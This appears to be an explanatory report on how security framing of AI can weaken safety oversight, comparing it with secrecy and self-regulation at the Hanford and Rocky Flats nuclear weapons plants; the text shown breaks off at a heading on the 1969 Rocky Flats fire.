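# How treating AI as a national security matter can weaken safety oversight

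## What changes when a technology becomes a national security matter

Governments treat some technologies mainly as matters of national security, meaning that they affect the defense or survival of the state. This treatment can be called security framing. Nuclear weapons have had this status in the United States since the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Secret aircraft, submarine reactors and certain dangerous pathogens gained it later, and artificial intelligence (AI) is gaining it now.

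National security status matters for safety because these technologies can also hurt people by accident. A reactor can leak, a laboratory can lose control of a virus, and an AI system can fail in a hospital or on a battlefield. Makers of civilian products with similar hazards answer to regulators, courts, legislators and reporters. People who run national security programs may answer to fewer of these, or to different ones. Scholars and lawmakers disagree about whether this makes the public less safe.

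### Securitization

Political scientists call the shift securitization. Ole Wæver introduced the idea in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde gave it its full form in *Security* (1998). Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* sets out the sequence the 1998 book describes. Someone, such as a minister, agency, lobbyist or pressure group, declares to an audience that a development threatens the survival of something people value, usually the state. If the audience accepts this claim, exceptional measures become possible, meaning steps outside normal rules and debate that the audience would otherwise have resisted. For example, a senator might tell colleagues that a rival power will dominate the country unless AI companies are free of safety rules. Here the rival's AI is the threat, Congress is the audience, and dropping the rules is the exceptional measure.

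In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, because the words themselves perform the act. An official who uses the word "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary". He added that people in power can always use the label to gain control of an issue.

They do not always succeed. According to the 1998 book, an issue becomes securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the book leaves unclear who the audience is and what counts as acceptance. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for instance, Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for Britain to join the invasion.

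An issue can be securitized whether or not the threat is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes a securitized issue as one whose portrayal as a danger has convinced people. Most Americans came to believe that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no such stockpiles. Soviet missiles, which did exist, were also the subject of a great deal of security rhetoric.

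The Copenhagen scholars regarded securitization as mostly bad because it limits political argument. Their judgment concerns democratic debate and does not settle whether a securitized technology injures more people than a civilian one. Later scholars also found that securitization can happen without any dramatic speech, through routine practices such as linking databases or founding specialist agencies. Stamping a safety report "secret" is another such practice.

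Security language about AI can also focus on either threats or risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells separated the two when they coded twenty-five American texts on AI. Threat language names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language focuses on the causes of possible harm and favors precautions and safety margins, much as a civilian regulator would. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the coded passages and militarization for under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were about 3 and 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. These counts measure vocabulary in a small, hand-picked set of documents and don't show how strictly either body would oversee a laboratory.

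### Safety and security

Safety is protection from accidents and unintended harm, while security is protection from hostile actions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example of each. A medical AI that gives some patients worse advice because of built-in biases has a safety problem, even if no hacker could steal its data. A self-driving car that drives well but lets a stranger take control remotely has a security problem.

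Accidents and attacks also need different remedies. Lin and colleagues compare a message garbled by line noise with one rewritten by an enemy. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal the noise, but an enemy can compute a new checksum for the altered text, so the sender also needs a secret key. An organization that is good at dealing with one of these problems is not necessarily good at dealing with the other.

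The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ties security to intentional acts and safety to harm from radiation "whatever the cause", but cautions in its glossary that there is no exact distinction between the two. A sabotaged reactor, for example, is a failure of both. Measures taken for one can also harm the other, and World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* reports that the IAEA official Juan Carlos Lentijo called for coordination to prevent this. The two aims often conflict over publication. A public account of how a system failed helps engineers elsewhere avoid the same failure, but it may also show an attacker where to strike. An agency whose main task is security therefore has good reason not to publish it.

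### Ordinary oversight of a civilian product

Prescription drugs are a fair example of oversight without a security framing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the rules for testing a new drug, so the maker, its competitors and doctors all know the standard. The maker needs a license to sell the drug, which the FDA grants only after its staff have reviewed the trial results and judged that the benefits outweigh the risks. FDA inspectors visit factories, where they can catch differences between what a company writes down and what it does.

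The public can learn about a drug from its label, a registry of trials and a database of suspected side effects. Independent researchers can search these sources for patterns that the company and the agency have missed. Harmed patients can sue, which can force the company to hand over internal documents. Congress can question the regulator, and reporters can take up complaints that others have ignored.

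Most of these forms of oversight came into play with the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Within two months, an FDA scientist criticized the agency at a Senate Finance Committee hearing. Newspapers printed company emails, and medical researchers studied documents released through thousands of lawsuits. Ordinary oversight does not guarantee safety, and all of this came too late for patients who had already had heart attacks. But the failure became public, and people outside Merck and the FDA could work out what had gone wrong and who had known.

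### Secrecy, exemption and urgency

Treating AI as a national security matter can weaken safety oversight in at least three ways. It can keep evidence secret, create exemptions from the rules, and add an urgency that makes the rules seem too slow to be worth having.

Classification is the main legal tool for keeping information secret. American officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do to national security. A person may read it only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Atomic energy law is stricter. Information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce the nuclear material in them is restricted as soon as it exists, before any official has reviewed it.

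Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption covers properly classified records. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, though judges seldom overrule an agency on what would damage national security. The act does not cover a private company's own files, so it applies to an AI company's safety test results only if a federal agency obtains a copy.

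When a program is secret, a safety rule can remain fully in force while nobody outside can tell whether the program obeys it. This happened with radioactive releases from Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. Secrecy does not always require formal classification. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a federal framework for AI models that amounted in practice to a licensing system. The administration had not released the framework, and outsiders could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. Licensing is a strict form of control, so strict controls can also be secret.

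A partial remedy for secrecy is to give security clearance to inspectors, auditors or legislators who are independent of the program. They can check the secret evidence but cannot show it to the public, which has to trust their conclusions.

A defense exemption frees military or intelligence activity from a rule that everyone else must follow. Even when the evidence is public, a person injured by that activity may find that nobody has broken a law. Private firms can benefit too. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for tighter control of the most capable AI models, warns that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the company should have foreseen the risk.

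How much an exemption from a civilian rule weakens safety depends on what replaces the rule. Sometimes the replacement is substantial. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites the US military's own engineering standard, MIL-STD-882, which sets thresholds for acceptable risk and directs engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimize the rest.

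People who argue from urgency can accept that a rule would prevent some harm but still oppose it because a rival will not wait. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the AI version of this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects this view and identifies three premises that must all be true for it to hold: the lead that a country gains by skipping rules lasts, the rules slow developers down meaningfully, and racing ahead without safeguards leaves the country more secure on balance.

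Urgency also applies more widely than secrecy and defense exemptions, which mostly cover government programs and their contractors. The argument that the AI race requires speed applies to any company in the race, including one that sells only to civilians.

When outsiders cannot see the evidence, have no law to enforce, or must stand aside for the sake of speed, whoever runs the program decides whether it is safe. The usual result is self-regulation, in which the body that makes or uses a technology also sets and enforces its safety rules. The IAEA's glossary has separate entries for the operator of a nuclear facility and the regulatory body with legal authority to permit its operation, but under self-regulation one body fills both roles. Its staff may be able and conscientious, but their superiors judge them on production, so a safety finding that halts it counts against them.

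Self-regulation is also common when a technology isn't treated as a security matter. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, AI companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The realistic alternative to a security agency overseeing AI may therefore be a company's own safety team rather than a regulator like the FDA.

### The case for security agencies

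That comparison supports the rival hypothesis that treating a dangerous technology as a security matter makes it safer. Security agencies have money, technical experts, the legal power to stop work, and long experience with strict control of people and materials. A civilian regulator may not have enough of any of these. The US Navy's reactors, for example, run under strict safety rules outside civilian licensing.

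*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* argues from such precedents. The Pentagon stations inspectors inside its contractors' plants to watch weapons being made, while outside researchers typically examine an AI company's work only after something has gone wrong. The paper proposes sorting AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and putting independent examiners inside the companies. The government would also publish the levels, so the plan would adopt the strict controls used in national security without the secrecy.

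Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how measures a government takes for its own security might protect everyone. A government that fears biological weapons could make AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make people in other countries safer. A government that wants to keep China from copying its best models could order companies to guard them better, which would also keep the models from terrorists. They still prefer ordinary risk management where it is enough. Many proposed rules for AI, such as reporting test results to the government, are routine in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But they concede that a system to register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

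Khlaaf and Myers West trace modern risk analysis to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at the level people already accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Explicit safety limits can therefore coexist with an arms race. Starr also held that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision and use talk of a race with China to discard standards that came out of the nuclear arms race.

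Congress was divided along similar lines in the fall of 2026. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) compares two House bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt these models. The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, on the argument that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The sponsors of both bills want the government to do more about AI, but they disagree about which part of the government should do it.

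### Four questions for any case

A plutonium plant and an AI testing program have little in common as machinery. Four questions make their oversight comparable.

- Who judges safety? It may be the program's own staff, another office of the same agency, or an outside body that can refuse permission.
- Who can see the evidence? The range runs from a handful of people with clearances, through cleared overseers, to anyone who files a request.
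- Which law applies? Civilian law may bind the program in full, or a defense exemption may lift it, with or without a military standard in its place.
- What happens when something goes wrong? A civilian accident can end in a recall, a lawsuit or a public hearing. In a secret program the same accident may end in an internal inquiry that no outsider reads, or in a faster and harsher correction than a civilian regulator could impose.

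## Hanford: secret radioactive releases and a self-regulating weapons agency

Hanford, in southeastern Washington State, was the world's first plutonium factory. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, picked the site in 1942 because the Columbia River could cool the reactors and few people lived nearby. Hanford's plutonium went into the first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico in July 1945, and into the Nagasaki bomb a month later (Gephart, 2010, *A Short History of Waste Management at the Hanford Site*).

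Neutrons inside the reactors turned some of the uranium fuel into plutonium. Workers then dissolved the fuel in acid to separate the plutonium from the leftover uranium and the radioactive waste. Most of the waste stayed in the liquid, but iodine escaped as a gas through a tall stack and settled on the surrounding land. The isotope iodine-131 caused the most concern. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, collects iodine, and children take in most of their dose by drinking milk from cows that have grazed on contaminated pasture.

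### One agency for production, secrecy and safety

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress moved the bomb program from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC owned the plants and the plutonium and had to meet the military's demand for bombs. It controlled all secret information about nuclear weapons and set the safety standards for its own operations. Private contractors ran the sites and answered to the AEC. At Hanford the contractor was General Electric, which had taken over from Du Pont after the war. No outside regulator could inspect a weapons plant or order it to stop.

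The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build nuclear power stations with a license from the AEC, but the AEC's own weapons plants needed no license. From then on, the agency regulated the safety of civilian reactors through published rules and public hearings, while regulating its own plants in secret. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC and could read secret files, but they tended to push it to build more and faster.

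In 1974 Congress split up the AEC, largely because the agency was promoting the industry it regulated. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing, which ended the conflict of interest for power stations. Hanford and the other weapons plants passed to a successor agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy (DOE). The conflict remained there because the DOE continued to judge the safety of its own plants.

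### Iodine releases in the 1940s

Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947, according to the 1995 *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential panel on secret Cold War radiation research. A curie is 37 billion radioactive disintegrations per second. The Health Physics Society (2004), a professional body for radiation safety, gives a total of 740,000 curies for 1944 to 1957, so more than nine-tenths of the iodine escaped before 1948. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station released about 15 curies of iodine-131.

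Hanford's radiation safety staff recognized early that iodine was the most immediate hazard, but the war limited their response and secrecy restricted what they could disclose. When Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation, Groves refused because it "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project". In 1946 the staff sent a biologist, Karl Herde, to find out how much iodine local livestock had absorbed. Two security agents went with him and introduced him to farmers as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. Herde held a radiation detector to the animals' throats while the agents distracted the owners.

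The AEC changed course soon after it took over in 1947. Its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". In 1948 the chairman of a working group on stack gases wrote that, because estimates of the risk were so uncertain, no limit above zero was satisfactory for the time being. Hanford could cut iodine emissions by waiting for weather that carried the gas away from the ground, filtering the exhaust, or letting the fuel cool longer before dissolving it. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so after 90 days of cooling only about one part in 2,400 remains. By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

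The AEC did this without any outside regulator, lawsuit or newspaper story, which counts against the view that a secret, self-regulating agency will always neglect safety. But people downwind learned almost nothing about what the AEC had done. When the AEC prepared a pamphlet on radioactive waste in 1948, the Defense Department objected that a description of Hanford's filters might help the Soviet Union hide its own plants. The AEC published the pamphlet in 1949 without specific figures, hoping to "dispel and allay possible latent hysteria".

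### The Green Run

In September 1949, American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Air Force then wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Soviet separation plants would give off radioactive gases that instruments might detect from a distance.

The Air Force had already tried this in the United States. Instruments on flights over Oak Ridge, the AEC's site in Tennessee, detected the gases from routine operations up to about 15 miles away. At Hanford, they could detect them only within 2 miles because the new controls had removed so much of the radioactivity. On October 25, 1949, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric agreed to release a more radioactive cloud on purpose. The test became known as the Green Run because it used "green" fuel, which had barely cooled.

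The operators planned to dissolve fuel after 16 days of cooling instead of the usual 90 to 100. After 16 days, a quarter of the iodine-131 remains, roughly 600 times as much as after 90 days. They also planned to switch off the stack's scrubbers, which would normally have caught about 90 percent of what came off. According to *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet by GAO, Congress's audit office, the short cooling time was meant to imitate Soviet practice, which American planners presumed was less careful.

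The plan also required weather without rain, fog or low cloud, and a light or moderate wind from the west or southwest. It called for a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies over cooler air, to keep the gas low but off the ground so that it would thin out before it reached anyone.

On the evening of December 2, the weather did not meet these conditions, but the test went ahead anyway. Participants later disagreed about who made that decision. Jack Healy of Hanford's radiation safety division said he made it himself and recalled no pressure from the Air Force. GAO consulted two contractor officials; one remembered the contractor's staff judging the weather acceptable, while the other remembered the Air Force overruling a reluctant AEC. Gizmodo quotes Hanford health official Carl Gamertsfelder as saying that he and his colleagues knew about the weather and did not want the release to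 go ahead in it.

Before the test, Hanford had predicted a release of about 4,000 curies of iodine-131. The plant recorded 7,800 curies over about twelve hours, along with about 20,000 curies of xenon, a less hazardous gas. A 1992 recalculation raised the iodine figure to about 11,000 curies. Even at 7,800 curies, the release was almost certainly Hanford's largest in a single day, though it was only about 1 percent of the total for the peak years.

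The cloud hung over the area for several days until a storm front carried it north-northeast. The National Park Service, which helps run a historical park at Hanford, says rain brought significant amounts of radioactive material down on Spokane and Walla Walla. An aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but shifting winds kept the crew from tracking them for the several hundred miles planned. On the ground, many measurements were spoiled because the instruments became contaminated.

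Hanford's staff measured radioactivity on plants at up to 400 times the level they considered safe for livestock over the long term. The Park Service puts the figure for the town of Kennewick at 600 times the tolerable amount. Some animal thyroids contained about 80 times the permitted concentration of iodine. In Richland, Walla Walla and Pendleton, radioactivity on vegetation exceeded the level at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would, by the 1990s, advise keeping food off the market.

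Nobody warned the residents before the test or told them afterward, and the surviving records contain no contemporary estimate of the doses they received. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk "negligible" in his secret monthly report for December, but added that the radiation safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". The results had come too close to significant levels, and the cloud had not spread as simple forecasts predicted.

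The Green Run seems to have had little intelligence value. The Advisory Committee searched the classified histories of the Air Force's atomic intelligence work and found no mention of the test. A 1952 AEC report on intelligence methods mentioned it only in a list of times technicians had used a particular instrument.

### How the releases became public

In February 1986 DOE gave in to requests from local activists and released 19,000 pages of documents about Hanford's early operations. Reporters and residents combing through them found references to a "Green Run" test, more than 36 years after it took place. In response to Freedom of Information Act requests, the government declassified the test report in 1989, except for several passages that the Air Force insisted on withholding. According to Goodman, a researcher who studied the releases, the government acknowledged the test's intelligence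 purpose only in 1993.

Senator John Glenn then asked GAO to look for similar cases. Its auditors documented twelve more planned releases at weapons sites between 1948 and 1952. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced an Openness Initiative to declassify the department's Cold War records. The initiative produced the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Studies* (1995), a series of interviews with early staff that included Healy's account of the Green Run. As Pentagon and DOE researchers searched their files, the number of known secret releases rose to several hundred. Most were small, and most came from tests of bomb components at Los Alamos.

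The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that the Air Force had good reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run. If the Soviet Union had known how the United States meant to measure Soviet plutonium production, it could have taken countermeasures. But an agency can warn people about a hazard without revealing its purpose or methods. Before many atomic bomb tests, the government gave public notice while keeping the bomb's design secret. With some warning, people near Hanford could have stayed indoors, changed what they ate or left for a few days.

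The committee also asked whether something like the Green Run could happen again, and answered "a qualified yes". Environmental law covered secret programs by 1995, but the government had no complete system for checking that those programs complied, and officials could still invoke national security to limit public review. The committee recommended an independent group to oversee classified research and a larger role for the EPA. In testimony published as *Health and Safety* (1996), GAO auditors examined the EPA's ability to do the job.

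### The health studies

To learn how the iodine had affected people, scientists first had to estimate how much had reached them, a process called dose reconstruction. The researchers began with plant records of how much fuel Hanford had dissolved and when. They then used weather records and computer models to estimate where the gas went, how much settled on pasture and how much passed into milk. Finally, they estimated each person's dose from where that person had lived and how much milk they drank as a child.

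Congress ordered a health study in 1988. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention managed it, and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle did the scientific work. CDC's *HTDS Guide* describes the design. The researchers started from 5,199 birth records of people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946, who were small children when the releases were highest. They found and examined 3,440 of these people. Some came from the three counties with the highest expected exposure, others from four counties with intermediate or low exposure. Thyroid specialists who did not know the participants' doses felt each person's neck, took blood and performed an ultrasound scan.

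*Hanford Thyroid Disease Study Final Report* (Davis, Kopecky and colleagues, 2002) found no link between radiation dose and any thyroid disease. People with high doses had about the same rates of thyroid cancer, benign nodules and underactive thyroids as people with low doses. The researchers also found no link when they repeated the analysis using people's home districts and milk drinking in place of estimated doses.

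A study of this kind would probably have detected a large effect. The National Research Council's *Review of the HTDS Draft Final Report*, an independent appraisal requested by the CDC, praised the choice of participants and the medical examinations. It also calculated that, under the researchers' own assumptions, they should have expected about 19 thyroid cancers without radiation and about 34 with it. The doctors had found 20. Chance can matter a good deal with numbers this small, but 20 is much closer to the number expected without radiation.

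The study could still have missed a small effect. Its dose estimates were weak because few measurements of iodine from the 1940s existed, and the researchers had to rely on parents' memories of how much milk a child drank 40 or 50 years earlier. For 38 percent of participants, they had nobody to ask. Errors like these blur the difference between high and low doses and can hide a real link. The reviewers concluded that the draft had overstated its certainty and that the data were probably compatible with a Utah study that had found more thyroid tumors, benign and malignant together, among people exposed as children to fallout from bomb tests. No study of this kind can determine what caused one person's disease.

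In Britain, *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* followed children exposed to iodine from a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. It found no excess of thyroid cancer either, though an earlier calculation had predicted about eight cases.

The Advisory Committee had reached a similar view of the harm by calculation. It estimated that the Green Run would cause 0.04 fatal cancers among the 30,000 people exposed, so most likely nobody died of it. For the much larger releases of 1945 to 1947, it expected about 1.6 cases of thyroid cancer among the 3,200 people in its calculation.

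Many residents did not believe the thyroid study. Friedman, in *Hanford Thyroid Disease Study*, reports that the draft findings upset people across the region when they came out in January 1999. Some members of the study's own advisory committee thought the scientists had overstated their case. Four years earlier, the Advisory Committee had heard from Tom Bailie, a farmer who grew up near the plant and described a "death mile" where every family had thyroid problems, cancer or handicapped children. The Advisory Committee doubted that any federally funded study, however well conducted, would persuade people like him. Because the government had hidden the releases, it could no longer reassure people even when it had good evidence.

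### How outside law returned

A Tennessee case brought the weapons plants under outside law. In 1983 DOE disclosed that its Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge had lost about two million pounds of mercury, much of it into the surrounding soil and water. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued Energy Secretary Donald Hodel. DOE argued that its powers under the Atomic Energy Act exempted the plant from the federal hazardous waste law. In *LEAF v. Hodel* (1984), a federal judge held that the waste law applied to Y-12 and that the plant was also violating the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit.

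The ruling in *LEAF v. Hodel* meant that states and the EPA could regulate hazardous chemicals at weapons plants across the country. DOE kept control of the radioactive material itself, so the same ruling in 1949 would not have stopped the Green Run.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at nuclear weapons plants. The Chernobyl disaster two years earlier had drawn attention to the aging U.S. weapons reactors, including one at Hanford that also had a graphite moderator and lacked a full containment building. The president appoints the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them. Members and staff hold security clearances, so they can enter secret plants and read secret files. The board publishes recommendations, and the secretary of energy must publicly accept or reject each one. It cannot fine the Department of Energy or shut a plant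 down, so it depends on publicity and on the secretary's reluctance to overrule experts publicly.

In 1989, DOE, the EPA and Washington State signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which set deadlines for cleaning up Hanford and let the EPA and the state enforce them. CRESP, a university consortium that studied the cleanup for DOE, names both as the department's regulators at the site. A 1992 law also let states fine federal facilities. By then the last of Hanford's plutonium reactors had stopped running. The government accepted outside enforcement there when it no longer needed the plutonium, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the new laws and how much from the falling demand.

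### Secrecy, old standards or a conflict of interest

The largest releases were mostly due to the war and to ignorance. Hanford was racing to make a bomb, it had no filters for iodine, and its scientists did not yet know that children took in iodine mainly through milk. Radiation limits were also looser. Around 1949, the committee whose advice the AEC followed recommended that members of the public receive no more than about 1.5 rem a year from radiation outside the body (a rem measures radiation's biological effect). By 1993, the limit for doses through the air from DOE sites was 0.01 rem, though the two limits do not cover quite the same exposure. Even an open, civilian plutonium plant would probably have released a great deal of iodine in 1945.

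The Advisory Committee found that the Green Run did not meet the safety practices of 1949, or even those of the wartime rush, so the standards of the time do not excuse it. No law capped the amount of iodine a plant could release, and participants told GAO that they had considered the test safe. But the test exceeded Hanford's own limits for contamination of vegetation and animals, and the operators switched off equipment they had installed to protect the public.

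A better explanation is that nobody who had a say was independent. The Air Force wanted the data, the AEC was its partner in the test, and General Electric worked for the AEC. Healy, who by his own account gave the go-ahead, worked in the division responsible for radiation safety but was also helping to run the experiment. He later suggested that Parker would have objected strongly if Parker had known about the risk from milk. Even so, the plant's safety staff could have addressed the risk only as the planners understood it, because no farmer, doctor or state official knew there was anything to ask about.

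The same program shows that secret work could include more independent advice. From 1949 to 1952 the Army tested radioactive weapons at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, scattering about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the desert. It first set up a panel of outside experts to examine the danger to civilians. The Advisory Committee thought Joseph Hamilton was a poor choice to chair the panel because he was enthusiastic about the weapons. But panel members raised questions about the hazard from blowing dust and made their approval depend on surveys of the first tests. The committee concluded that the panel as a whole had acted responsibly.

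The AEC's record with civilian reactors helps separate the effects of its conflict of interest from the effects of secrecy. The agency both promoted and licensed nuclear power, so it had a conflict there too, but most of the safety evidence was not classified. In 1972 the AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to prevent a reactor from melting down if it loses its normal coolant. Critics cross-examined AEC officials, and some of the agency's own experts admitted doubts about the systems. Two years later Congress voted to abolish the agency. At Hanford the same conflict of interest lasted until the late 1980s.

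The comparison is imperfect, because the military needed plutonium more urgently than the country needed any one power station, and the weapons plants were both secret and exempt from licensing. It still suggests that the conflict of interest contributed a lot to bad decisions and that secrecy made them much harder to correct. Evidence was also lost because of secrecy, since researchers who had known about the releases in 1950 could have asked parents what their children were drinking that week.

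Officials also had reasons other than national security for keeping safety information secret. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing because of contamination. Officials worried that publishing the figures would help the Soviet Union calculate Hanford's output, but they also worried about public relations, and they issued no warning about the fish until many years later. According to a 1946 Los Alamos memo, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, had asked for reports on health problems to be classified separately. Its author believed the aim was to protect the project against lawsuits. When an agency can classify its own safety records, officials can use that power to avoid embarrassment and liability, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are doing so or protecting national security.

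### Reactors for national security in 2025 and 2026

DOE has orders to get reactors built quickly, and it is again judging their safety. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, on reactors for national security, told DOE to begin designating AI data centers located at its sites or operated in coordination with them as critical defense facilities, where appropriate. In federal power law, this label concerns protecting a site's electricity supply. It gives the reactors that power the data centers a national security purpose, but it does not exempt the AI models running there from safety rules.

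Another of the orders created a program for DOE to authorize privately built experimental reactors, with a target of at least three in operation by July 4, 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which holds public proceedings, would normally review such designs. DOE had previously used its own rules for a small number of experimental reactors on government property. The new program covers more designs, and several of the reactors are being built outside the national laboratories.

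In January, Brumfiel (2026) revealed in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that DOE had overhauled its safety directives for these reactors over the fall and winter. DOE had shared the new version with the companies it was regulating but not with the public. The changes cut requirements for security and environmental protection. In a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) objected that DOE had replaced hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with vague standards that would be hard to enforce.

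Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy under President Biden, told NPR (2026) that she could think of several reasons for writing such rules in secret "and none of them are great". She knew the people working there and expected them to look out for safety, but said they still needed rules to support and enforce a safety culture. Larson (2026), who supports the program, calls the four orders a "historic liftoff" for American nuclear energy in *America Needs a Fifth Nuclear Executive Order*.

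Days after the first report, the administration excluded the new test reactors from a major environmental law. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the law would have required their builders to disclose possible environmental harm, and that it typically required a public assessment of what an accident could do. In late February, Michigan Public reported that DOE had posted the rewritten rules on its Idaho office's website, after ten companies had already received them.

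The secrecy lasted months, compared with decades at Hanford, and it did not rest on a claim that the rules would help an enemy. In other ways the program is closer to the AEC's civilian work before 1974, since one agency both promotes private reactors and decides whether they are safe. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can do little here, because Congress created it to oversee defense plants, not commercial designs.

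DOE's decisions can now also affect civilian licensing. In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a final rule for commercial reactors whose designs DOE or the Department of War has already authorized as demonstrations. Companies may use the analyses and test data from those programs to support a license application. According to Hale (2026), *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, the NRC says that the rule will make its reviews more efficient and that it will still evaluate each commercial project's safety independently.

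## Rocky Flats: plutonium fires, an FBI raid and a sealed grand jury report

Hanford made plutonium, and workers at Rocky Flats cast, rolled and machined it into pits, the cores that set off a nuclear weapon. Rocky Flats opened in the early 1950s on a windy plateau about 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver. The AEC owned the plant, and Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. In its history of the site, the Department of Energy acknowledges that weapons production came first because of the arms race and that cleanup mostly meant responding to mistakes and leaking containers.

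At Rocky Flats, as at Hanford, the agency that needed the plant's output also judged the plant's safety. Rocky Flats was much closer to a large city than Hanford, and it became the first DOE plant where federal prosecutors brought a criminal case over pollution.

### Why plutonium burns

Plutonium metal reacts with oxygen and gives off heat. A solid lump reacts slowly, but chips and shavings have a lot of surface for their weight and can catch fire by themselves. The burning metal gives off no smoke, smell or flame until something near it catches fire. As the metal burns, it turns into plutonium oxide, which is most dangerous as a fine dust because inhaled particles can stay in the lungs and irradiate them for years.

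Workers at Rocky Flats handled plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves. Fans drew air out of the gloveboxes through filters that trapped dust. The windows were Plexiglas, which burns well. *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (ChemRisk, 1992), a history of the plant's accidents written for a state health study, counts 623 reportable fires from 1955 through 1974, most of them small.

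Firefighters also had to worry about an accidental nuclear chain reaction, which can start when too much plutonium collects in one place. Water makes this more likely because it slows neutrons down, so the plant was reluctant to use water on plutonium fires.

### The fire of 1957

On the night of September 11, 1957, plutonium scraps ignited in a glovebox. Two guards on their rounds found the fire at about 10:10. Firefighters tried carbon dioxide, which did not work. At 10:37 they turned on a water spray, which put out the glovebox fire a minute later without causing a chain reaction.

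By then the fire had spread to a bank of 620 filters on the floor above. At 10:25 the staff had ordered the exhaust fans turned up to high speed, and the draft had pulled flames and hot gas into the filters. People at the plant had known for some time that these filters could burn, but no others on the market trapped plutonium well enough. At 10:39 gases exploded in the exhaust duct and spread plutonium through most of the building. The filters burned until about 2 a.m.

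Nobody was monitoring the outside air specifically for plutonium, so estimates of how much escaped vary widely. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (Campbell, 2022), a fire protection engineer's review, puts the release at 4 to 25 grams, while another estimate is about 290 grams. The dispute lasted for decades, and *Report of December 8, 1997 Workshop* (O'Neill, 1998) describes a meeting where residents could challenge the state study's figures for the fire.

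According to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, in 1957 neither residents nor the state government learned that a major release had occurred, so residents had nothing to challenge. The federal government had not even confirmed that the plant handled plutonium.

### The fire of 1969

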